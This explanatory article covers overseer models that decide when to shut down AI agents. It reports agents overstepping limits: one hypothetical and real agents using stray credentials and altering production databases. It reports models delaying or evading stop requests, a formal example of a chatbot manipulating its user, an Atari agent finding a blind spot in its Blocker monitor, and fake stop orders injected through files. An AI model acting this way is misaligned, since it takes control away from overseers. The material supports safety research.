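# Overseer models that decide when an AI agent should be shut down

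## What a shutdown overseer is and why one would be built

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and starts other programs, often for hours at a time. Sometimes someone has to stop an agent before it finishes, because it has misread its instructions or is about to do damage. A shutdown overseer is the person or system that watches the agent, judges whether it should continue, and can order it to stop. The overseer is usually a person, but it can also be a *learned overseer*, a model trained on human judgements or values that decides in a person's place, or before anyone calls a person.

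Researchers have worked on AI shutdown since at least 2015, mostly through theory. By 2026, oversight had become routine engineering work because companies were letting coding agents run with little supervision and needed a way to monitor them.

### An agent left to work overnight

An engineer might leave a coding agent running overnight on a company's servers, with instructions to clean up old branches (separate copies of the code where people try out changes), speed up a slow report, and have everything ready for review by morning. The agent has a command line and can start helper programs. Around two in the morning, while the engineer is asleep, a command fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent searches the configuration files, finds an access token issued for another purpose, and uses it to start restructuring the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

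The story is invented, but it is made up of things that real agents do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company about its coding agent, describes agents that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, searched for other credentials after an access error, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. It is also ordinary for agents to run overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro has research agents work through the night and return finished code for review by morning.

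### Who decides?

The oldest way to stop an agent is for a person to press a button. A person has the authority to stop it and usually knows what the work is for. But the engineer in the example is asleep, and an agent that had to ask before every command would sit idle until morning. Even an engineer who stayed up might not help much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine ones. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, so it has an interest in this result. The testers were also not guarding their own code, and a careful owner might well refuse more than 17%. For a long run, though, the decline matters more than the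 starting rate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or multiply in parallel.

The agent could also judge for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for people, in expectation, than stopping, given the information available to the human overseer. It may also shut down in other cases. Nobody would have to supervise such an agent constantly, but it would be using the same judgement to check its conduct as it used to decide what to do. An agent that thought it was allowed to use a stray token will probably still think so when it reviews its own conduct a few minutes later. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, accepts that an agent which always did what people want would also shut down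 when they want. He doubts that developers can count on building one, because human preferences are complex and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train.

Self-judgement can also take control away from people, even when the agent judges correctly. In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot can manipulate its user and then do the opposite of what the user asks. The chatbot still counts as shutdown aligned if it has worked out what the user really values and shuts down when those values require it.

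The remaining answer is a separate learned overseer, which can check a command before it runs, is as attentive at night as during the day, and can read more than a person can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. It argues that approving actions one at a time is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. The overnight agent is a small example. Reading a configuration file, using a token and altering a database are each routine. A reviewer has to connect the failed command, the search and the borrowed token to see what is wrong, and by morning the record may run to thousands of lines.

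Overseers vary in how separate they are from the agents they monitor. If a developer builds an overseer from the same family of models as the agent, the two may share blind spots.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Any of these deciders can order a stop, but the order is only useful if the agent doesn't block it. Thornley starts with an easy case, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. It has no information that people could switch it off and no means of preventing them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. But an agent with a network connection and some grasp of its own situation could disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats. Many goals would give it reason to do so, because an agent that keeps running is better able to achieve them. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're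 dead". "Reason" here means only that plans in which the agent keeps running score higher by its own goal, and it doesn't imply fear or a will to live.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running and choose among three other lasting outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is given a random value, shutdown will be the best one time in four, so for three quarters of the possible goals the best plan is to keep running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. In environments with certain symmetries, which many environments with a shutdown option have, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems concern optimal behaviour, and Turner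 and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the behaviour that real systems learn.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take a step in that direction. They consider every goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training, and note that training doesn't constrain how such a goal values situations the agent never met. If a goal favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent could return to repeatedly leaves its behaviour in training unchanged. But the altered goal favours staying on, because the value of shutdown counts only once while the value of the other state counts each time the agent returns to it. With $n$ such states to swap with, $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown; with four states that is 80%.

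Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the proof needs: the agent learns a goal at all, training picks that goal at random from those that fit, rewards are never negative, the agent gives heavy weight to the future, and nothing familiar from training is reachable from the new situation. Some of these fit the overnight agent badly. A company's servers look much like the ones in the agent's training, and if its developers trained it to stop on request, its goal was hardly picked at random.

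Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, can conflict with self-preservation. Staying on could therefore serve one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole. Thorstad mainly disputes the use of this argument to predict existential catastrophe, adding that a catastrophe would itself wreck many of the goals an agent might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in Turner and colleagues' paper, which conjectures, without extended argument, a link between avoiding shutdown and accumulating resources at others' expense.

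These are fair objections to the catastrophic conclusion, but a company with a coding agent needs a much smaller premise to justify an overseer, which is that some agents will sometimes carry on after an order to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *ShutdownMod*. They took recorded runs from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They inserted a request to stop at ten points in each run, in six different wordings, and gave the model a way to check that the request was genuine. Across seven current models and 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest overall rate for a single model on one of these sets was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench,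 and it rose to 21.6% when the request came near the start of a run.

Current agents mostly stop when asked. When they did not, their most common explanation on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of refusals and evasions). On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no justification, 14.4% said the work was nearly finished, and 12.0% said the task came first. In one run, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was authentic but delayed stopping because it had not yet submitted its completed fix, a small-scale case of Russell's coffee example. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons models state may not be the real causes.

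### Corrigibility

The name for what a well-behaved agent has here is *corrigibility*: a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating those who correct it. The term's usual reference point is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who give four informal criteria. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
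2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the breakage;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

This requires more than exiting on command. The overnight agent would also have to give an honest account of the borrowed token, report it if the program monitoring it crashed, and make sure the helper programs it launched could be stopped. Biyani and colleagues' test covers only part of the first criterion.

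Soares and colleagues wanted agents that never have an incentive to resist shutdown. They thought it unwise to build an agent that has this incentive and then rely on external restraints, since a capable enough agent might find a way around them. A learned overseer placed over an incorrigible agent is one such restraint. One reason to build it anyway is that nobody has a dependable way to make agents corrigible. Carey and Everitt reviewed the algorithms proposed before 2023 and found none that gave a system the incentive to accept correction across even simple toy examples. Another reason is that even if an agent doesn't resist shutdown, someone or something still has to notice when it should be stopped.

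### What the overseer has to get right

For the company to leave its servers in a learned overseer's care, three things must hold.

The overseer must rank outcomes as people do. If it learned in training to rank a fast report above an intact customer database, it will let the agent keep restructuring the database.

The overseer must also have accurate beliefs about the agent's actions and their circumstances. Even an overseer with impeccable values will let the agent continue if the overseer mistakes the production database for a test copy or wrongly assumes that the engineer granted the token.

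Finally, its verdict must take effect. The agent has to stop, along with anything it has set running, and for that it has to recognise the order as genuine. This is harder than it sounds. When Biyani and colleagues ran their benchmark tests without any means of verifying the request, non-compliance mostly rose, for Anthropic's Fable 5 from 0% to 23.0% on Terminal-Bench. They then planted a fake stop order in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. An agent that halts for any text resembling an order hands the off-switch to whoever can write to its files. (Carey and Everitt give formal conditions for a safe stop, under the names vigilance, obedience and caution.)

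An overseer whose values or beliefs fall short can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed stop*, or false negative, is when it lets an agent continue that it should have stopped. A *false stop*, or false positive, is when it stops an agent that should have continued. Stopping every agent would eliminate missed stops, but then the agents would do no useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly describes agents that shut themselves down at the first opportunity as fairly safe but not very useful.

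The harm from a false stop depends on the kind of stop. The mildest is *blocking one action*, which prevents a command from running and leaves the agent to look for another way. *Pausing the session* halts all work until a person has reviewed it. *Full shutdown* ends the run, including any helper programs. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's overseer can use all three in turn. When it blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the session pauses and a person takes over. If no person is available, as on the company's servers at night, the system terminates the process.

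Suppose the overnight agent issues 2,000 harmless commands and the overseer wrongly objects to one in every 200, making ten false stops. If each stop blocks a single command, the agent loses a few minutes finding other routes. If each stop pauses the session, the first one leaves the agent idle until the engineer wakes up. A full shutdown loses the rest of the night's work, and can do damage if it happens halfway through a change to the database. The harm from a missed stop depends instead on what the agent does next. An overseer can order a milder stop on weaker evidence, but blocking one command does little about an agent that goes on to try another route to the same end.

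No overseer trained on human judgements will match human values exactly or have complete information about what an agent did. If an overseer's values or its beliefs about the agent are partly wrong, can people still rely on it to stop the agent at the right moments?

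## Setting the rule for when to stop an agent

To judge an overseer, people first have to decide when it should have ordered a stop. Carey and Everitt answer this exactly, using a small formal model of shutdown. They prove that people come to no net harm, on average, when three conditions on the agent and its overseer hold. They had a human overseer in mind, but their model doesn't restrict how the overseer decides. A learned overseer can therefore take the person's place, provided that the model's final score still reflects what people value.

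### The shutdown problem

The problem has five parts, in order of time:

1. *First decision* ($D_1$). The agent acts before the overseer reaches a verdict.
2. *Stop request* ($R$). The overseer orders a stop ($R=0$) or lets the agent continue ($R=1$).
3. *Second decision* ($D_2$). The agent chooses how to respond.
4. *Shutdown* ($S$). Either the agent and any agents it created have shut down ($S=0$), or something is still running.
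5. *Human utility* ($U$). A number measures how good the result is for people, with zero as the neutral level.

Each part can influence the ones after it. For the overnight coding agent, $D_1$ covers the search for the token, the start of work on the database, and anything the agent wrote in its log, which affects what the overseer sees. The model separates $D_2$ from $S$ because what the agent chooses can differ from whether it actually shuts down. An agent may try to comply and fail because a helper program it launched keeps running. Or someone may cut the power, which stops the agent without its cooperation.

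This model has only one request, but an overseer watching a coding agent judges it repeatedly. Carey and Everitt handle longer runs by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem, where $D_1$ is everything the agent has done so far and $D_2$ is its next choice.

### Vigilance, obedience and caution

Let $I$ stand for everything the overseer can observe, and $\pi$ for the agent's policy, meaning how it acts in every situation it might meet. $U_{S=0}$ is the utility people would get if the agent shut down. The overseer is *vigilant* if

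$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid I] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid I] \;\Rightarrow\; R=0.$$

A vigilant overseer orders a stop whenever people can expect a worse result from letting the agent proceed than from shutting it down. It may also order stops that nobody needed. The expected result depends on what the agent will actually do, not on what the overseer believes it will do, so an overseer that values the customer database correctly but wrongly trusts the agent to leave it alone is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt point out that an overseer with poor information can still be vigilant by stopping the agent very often, and that knowing more about what the agent will do lets it stay vigilant with fewer stops.

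The agent is *obedient* if

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(R=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the request to "stop" from outside, whatever the overseer would have ordered. The agent must therefore obey even orders that never come up in normal operation. An agent that obeys only the orders it actually receives meets a weaker condition, and may behave differently when an unusual order arrives.

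Those two conditions leave a loophole. Suppose the overnight agent deletes the old database before it has finished building the new one. Stopping it now would leave customers with nothing, so a vigilant overseer could reasonably let it finish. The agent has made itself indispensable without disobeying anyone. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by requiring the agent to be *cautious*:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

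A cautious agent works so that shutting it down does no net harm in expectation. For the database, that could mean keeping the old copy until the new one works. Because the formula is an average, there may still be a few moments when shutting the agent down would do harm.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and its conduct leaves the overseer vigilant. The proof that such an agent does no net harm is short. Sort everything the overseer might observe into two groups. In one group, proceeding would be worse than shutting down. There the vigilant overseer orders a stop and the obedient agent shuts down, so people get the shutdown result. In the other group, proceeding is at least as good as shutting down, simply because of how the groups were sorted. Putting the groups together,

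$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

where the last step is caution.

This guarantee covers safety, not usefulness. Carey and Everitt also stress that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. A company that replaces its engineer with a learned overseer therefore can't assume the guarantee still holds, because the model might misinterpret reports that kept the engineer well informed.

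The guarantee also requires vigilance to hold with probability one, which no trained model will achieve. A weaker guarantee still holds if failures are rare. If the overseer misses a needed stop with probability $\varepsilon$, and a miss leaves people at most $H$ worse off than a stop would have, the same steps give $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - \varepsilon H$. Rare misses do little harm on average if $H$ is modest, but even a very small $\varepsilon$ may be too much if a miss could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records.

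### Two chatbots with the same score

A good average result doesn't prove that anyone is in control of an agent. Carey and Everitt show this with equations for a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The user's hidden preference $l$ is 1 if the conversation is good for them and 0 if it is bad, with equal probability. The chatbot either manipulates the user ($m=1$) or doesn't ($m=0$). The user's request matches their preference unless the chatbot manipulates them, which flips the request. If the chatbot continues, the user gains 1 when $l=1$ and loses 1 when $l=0$. If it shuts down, the user gets 0.

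| The chatbot's policy | Conversation is bad for the user | Conversation is good for the user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | User asks to stop, it stops: 0 | User asks to continue, it continues: +1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, inverts the request | User asks to continue, it stops: 0 | User asks to stop, it continues: +1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | User asks to continue, it continues: −1 | User asks to stop, it stops: 0 | −1/2 |

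The chatbot that manipulates and obeys follows every order, but it causes harm because it has ruined the user's vigilance and so obeys the wrong orders. With the chatbot that manipulates and inverts, the user gets exactly what an honest, obedient chatbot would have provided, even though every request has the opposite effect to the one intended.

That chatbot is shutdown aligned, because it shuts down in every conversation that is bad for the user. Carey and Everitt prove that shutdown alignment plus caution also guarantees non-negative expected utility. The argument is nearly the same as before, except that the agent shuts down at the right times by itself. A developer who looked only at average outcomes would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

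The difference appears when the user's values change. Suppose the user now cares only about being obeyed, so a chatbot scores +1 when it follows a request and −1 when it doesn't. The inverting chatbot scores −1 every time. A chatbot that always shut down would follow the request half the time and average 0, so the user would be better off with no chatbot than with the inverting one. The honest chatbot scores +1. Carey and Everitt call a policy *non-obstructive*, a term from Alexander Turner, if it does at least as well as shutdown even after people's values change and their requests change accordingly. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the overseer vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

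The "only if" half of that proof matters for learned overseers. If an agent has any chance of disobeying, or an overseer has any chance of lapsing, there is a possible set of human values under which exactly those cases are arbitrarily bad. So no error rate above zero is low enough to guarantee that people stay in control whatever they might come to value. A company can still aim for the weaker goal of keeping losses tolerable under the values its users actually have.

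The inverting chatbot also fails if its manipulation doesn't work, because the user's requests are then accurate and inverting them yields −1/2. It therefore needs a correct model of its user, while the honest chatbot only has to follow the user's requests. Carey and Everitt show that, under certain conditions, an agent unsure of what people want can be shutdown aligned only by letting the human give an accurate instruction and then following it. These conditions include that the agent is cautious, can bring about its own shutdown, and doesn't shut down in every case.

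Even a shutdown instructable agent can manipulate people about things other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The benefit outweighs the harm, so a vigilant overseer has no duty to stop it. Soares and colleagues' version of corrigibility forbids any attempt to manipulate people. Carey and Everitt define their version by behaviour because outsiders can test it without looking inside the agent.

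*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that corrigibility and net benefit are, in general, logically independent. The inverting chatbot benefits its user without being correctable. Conversely, an honest agent that stops whenever its overseer orders it to is corrigible, but it may not be beneficial if the overseer never notices anything wrong.

### Turning vigilance into a threshold

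An overseer that stops every agent will never miss one that should be stopped, but it will also prevent any work from getting done, so a company has to weigh false stops as well as missed ones. Both errors can occur even with a device as simple as an escalator's emergency stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where riders passed a man trapped on an escalator for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the button. He later died. Pressing the button without cause can also injure riders, because the steps stop suddenly.

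For an agent, let $p$ be the probability that continuing would do harm, given what the overseer can see. Let $B$ be the cost of a false stop and $H$ the harm that a correct stop averts. Stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$, and continuing has an expected cost of $pH$. The overseer should stop the agent when $pH > (1-p)B$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a false stop and a missed stop are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If $B=1$ and $H=99$, it is 1%. When the probability that an agent will do something wrong is just above 1%, the overseer is right to stop it, even though nearly 99 in 100 such agents would have done nothing wrong. This surprises people who expect a good overseer's objections to usually be correct.

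The threshold depends only on the ratio of $H$ to $B$, so the rule needs much less than a complete account of human values. This is an advantage over Carey and Everitt's definitions of vigilance and caution, which they concede include the human's true utility function. A developer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less use for a stop button. Someone still has to choose the ratio, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers set thresholds to suit their circumstances and tolerance for risk.

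Writing the rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see what happens when the overseer is partly wrong. The overseer should stop the agent when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{H}{B} > 1.$$

The first factor is a belief about the agent and the second is a value judgement, but underestimating either by the same proportion has the same effect on the verdict. Suppose the correct threshold is 1%, but the overseer has learned to treat the loss of a database as half as bad as people think it is. Its threshold rises to about 2%, so it wrongly lets the agent continue when the probability of harm is between 1% and 2%. An overseer with the right values that estimates the odds of harm at half their true value makes the same mistakes. If either factor is ten times too low, the effective threshold is about 9%.

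A moderate error in the ratio therefore does moderate damage, and the overseer will still give the right verdict in most cases. But factual mistakes often cause much larger errors. An overseer that believes the production database is a test copy may put the odds of harm thousands of times too low, and no reasonable adjustment of $H$ will make up for that.

### When harmful sessions are rare

The probability $p$ depends on how common harm is and on how suspicious a session looks. An overseer might watch a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. If it stops 95% of the harmful sessions and 0.4% of the others, it makes 95 correct stops and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 2.3% of its stops are correct.

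Each stop is still strong evidence of harm, because a harmful session is more than 230 times as likely to trigger one as a harmless session. But harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so most stopped sessions are harmless.

The overseer's stops avert $95H$ of harm and lose about $4{,}000B$, so it is worth having only if $H$ is more than roughly 42 times $B$. With $H=99$ and $B=1$, the company averts 9,405 units of harm and loses 4,000. With $H=20$ and the same $B$, it averts only 1,900 for the same loss, and would do better to switch the overseer off or make it harder to trigger. These figures leave out the time people spend reviewing the false stops.

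Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% only increases the share of stops that are correct from 2.3% to 2.4%. Cutting the false-stop rate to 0.04% increases that share to about 19% and lowers the break-even point to roughly $H=4B$. A developer with $H$ near 99 should therefore work on reducing false stops first. If a missed stop is more than about 720 times as bad as a false one, catching the last five harmful sessions helps more.

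Much of this depends on the assumed rate of 100 harmful sessions in a million, which a company usually has to guess. If only ten sessions in a million were harmful, $H$ would have to exceed about 420 times $B$ with the same overseer. A company that copies another's threshold may therefore get poor results even with an identical overseer, because its agents cause harm more or less often.

### What counts as a safe shutdown

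This section has so far treated a stop as a single event with a known loss. Carey and Everitt warn that this holds only for simple systems. Switching off an AI system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

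Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez, a legal scholar, objects that the Act doesn't specify what a safe state is. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop in only seven, none of which fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume. He notes that one button stops an escalator, but operators must shut down a process plant in sequence, and a stop on a railway affects a network. With AI agents, several parties also share control, and an agent stopped in one place may leave work running in another.

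People often lack the technical means to stop an agent. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means for agentic systems and a lack of legal authority for informational and economic harms. The coding depends on how the models read the incident reports, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

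Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the most concrete procedure for stopping work that an agent has delegated. Lu, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes that the surrounding system log every task the agent starts, delegates or schedules in a record the agent can't alter. A shutdown controller then uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules, and revoke access. The controller also has to disable saved instructions that could restart the work.

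An agent might have set up a program that starts a new task when the agent stops sending it signals, so the controller must disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that people depend on, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent is stopped. Afterwards, an independent verifier checks for surviving processes, pending tasks and access rights. In an emergency, the controller stops the agent without waiting for the verifier.

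For the overnight agent, a safe shutdown might mean undoing the half-finished change to the database, ending the helper programs, cancelling the borrowed token, and leaving the log intact for the engineer. Killing the agent's process would do none of this. A stop can also affect more than its target. Lu notes that when the task records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work. Perez describes a much larger case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The loss from a stop, $B$, therefore depends partly on how precisely the available controls can be targeted.

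Lu's procedure is for test environments, where the evaluators control most of what surrounds the agent. A deployed agent may already have sent an email or changed another company's system, and shutting it down may not undo that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting an agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

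Formal definitions can account for some of this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* treats shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, and lets a developer count only harmless shutdowns as safe. It also allows an agent to resist for a while if it shuts down later, though the agent could do damage in the meantime, such as by rewriting a database. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on them. He also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to bring about its own shutdown, because it might be better for an agent about to cause a catastrophe to ask to be shut down.

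### When a pause is the better stop

An overseer that can stop an agent in several ways needs several thresholds. The figures below are invented examples, measured in hours of work, for a session in which the agent could do damage equal to 100 hours of work.

| Response | Cost if the agent is harmless | Damage remaining if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | 0 | 100 |
| Block one command | 0.1 | 50 |
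| Pause the session | 4 | 5 |
| Full shutdown | 10 | 0 |

Blocking a command leaves half the expected damage because the agent may find another route. Pausing leaves a little of it because a helper program may keep running. The overseer can use the same formula to decide on each stronger stop, with $B$ as the extra cost of that stop and $H$ as the extra damage it prevents. Blocking is best when the probability of harm is between about 0.2% and 8%, pausing between 8% and 55%, and full shutdown above 55%.

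Much of the time lost to a pause comes from waiting until morning. If an on-call engineer could look at the session within minutes, a false pause might delay the work by only half an hour, and pausing would become the best response at just under 1%. A pause preserves the work and gives someone time to find out whether the agent had permission to use the token, which would be a better basis for deciding whether to shut it down than any threshold.

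That holds only if the session is safe to pause. An agent halfway through a change to a live database may have locked tables that customers need, and a pause would leave them locked all night. The overseer would do better to have the change undone, or to let the agent reach the next safe point before pausing it. Waiting for a review is also a mistake when the danger is already spreading. Lu would let supervisors pause a doubtful action for human review, but once activity could affect real systems or people outside the test environment, Lu requires an immediate stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

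## Training the overseer on human judgements

The stopping rule needs a probability of harm and a ratio of costs. Nobody can write those down in advance for every command an agent might run, so developers have to get them from people. They can train the overseer by *imitation*, recording when people order stops and teaching it to do the same at those moments. Or they can use *value inference*, where the overseer infers what people care about from their behaviour and stops the agent when it expects a result they would object to.

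### Copying stops or inferring values

An imitator learns from examples that pair a situation and a proposed action with a label, "stopped" or "allowed", but give no reason for the decision. If engineers block every command that deletes a database, the imitator will block such commands too, but it may have learned to react to the word "drop" rather than to the loss of customer records.

An overseer trained on human judgements copies human mistakes. An overseer that perfectly imitated the paid testers in Anthropic's study would let most dangerous commands through, as they did. It would also become less strict late in a session, because the number of earlier requests helps to predict what a tired person will do.

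Value inference treats each stop as evidence about what the person wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that the kind of feedback they choose is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain what it did wrong, which suggests that switching it off was a better response. If the engineer shuts down the overnight agent when they could have typed "use the test copy", the overseer can infer that the problem was worse than a wrong filename.

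An overseer can allow for human mistakes when it infers what people want, but only if the developer knows how people make them. An overseer that underestimates human error will treat oversights as preferences. Suppose an engineer approves a command that uses a stray token, and the overseer must estimate whether the engineer minds the agent using it. Someone who doesn't mind approves 97% of the time. If the overseer's error model sets the approval rate for someone who does mind at 2%, the approval multiplies the odds that the engineer doesn't mind by nearly 50. If it sets that rate at 95%, to account for tired reviewers, the approval multiplies the odds by only 1.02 and is almost worthless as evidence.

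The two methods also behave differently in situations that the data don't cover. An imitator relies on resemblance to past cases, so it may allow a harmful command that is unlike any people have blocked. A value model may rate a command that blanks every customer record as badly as one that deletes the database, even if nobody has blocked such a command before. But it has to predict the command's result correctly first, and a wrong value affects every verdict that depends on it.

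People also disagree about when to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trained language models to predict when users of a web-browsing agent would intervene, training one general model and separate ones for groups of users with different habits. The data held about seven steps without an intervention for each step with one, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right about 87% of the time but useless as an overseer. Users may also take over because an agent is slow or clumsy, and a model trained to imitate them would learn to stop agents that were doing no harm.

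### The Blocker experiments

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment on imitation in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn a task by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error. A person can prevent such errors by watching every move, but nobody can watch the 100 million moves an agent may need. So a person watched for a few hours, and the researchers then trained a model, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions and take over.

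Saunders and colleagues used three Atari video games, slowed down so a person could keep up. For about four and a half hours, one of two authors watched each frame along with the move the agent was about to make. If the move was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, called the Blocker, on the frames, the moves and the person's decisions. The Blocker gave each move a score, and they set the blocking threshold low to avoid missing catastrophic moves, even if that meant blocking some safe ones. It then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

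Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the experimenters chose an outcome in each game to count as one.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

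Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised, including one that the experimenters had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. Agents that lost a large number of points for each catastrophe caused far fewer, but never stopped entirely. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game kept learning, and its probability of making a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten, until it made the move again and relearned the penalty. An overseer is therefore still needed after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

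The Blocker performed poorly on Road Runner at first. The player runs from a coyote and collects points, and agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat Level 1, where points are easier to get. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker's training frames contained little like this, and the agent died there repeatedly, almost as often as an agent with no oversight would.

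Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the problem had come from the Blocker copying a person's labelling mistakes. Nobody knew the labels needed correcting until the agent had exploited the Blocker's weakness.

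### How much labelling an overseer needs

Four and a half hours was enough because the agents began by making catastrophic moves constantly. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one move, $\rho$ is the number of moves for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per move, one move in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that already knew to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 moves. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days, for one of the simplest rules imaginable.

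Coding agents resemble the well-behaved agent. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge a command, one command in 10,000 is harmful, and the overseer needs 1,000 harmful examples, labelling would take more than nine years of non-stop work. These figures are invented, but in general, the better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to collect examples of it behaving badly.

Developers can reduce the human labour needed by choosing what people label. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay at the left of the screen after its first penalties, so it rarely threatened the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to threaten them would take 70 hours, and solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. They also suggested using agents to look for catastrophes, calling a person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation,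 and asking people to explain why they stopped the agent.

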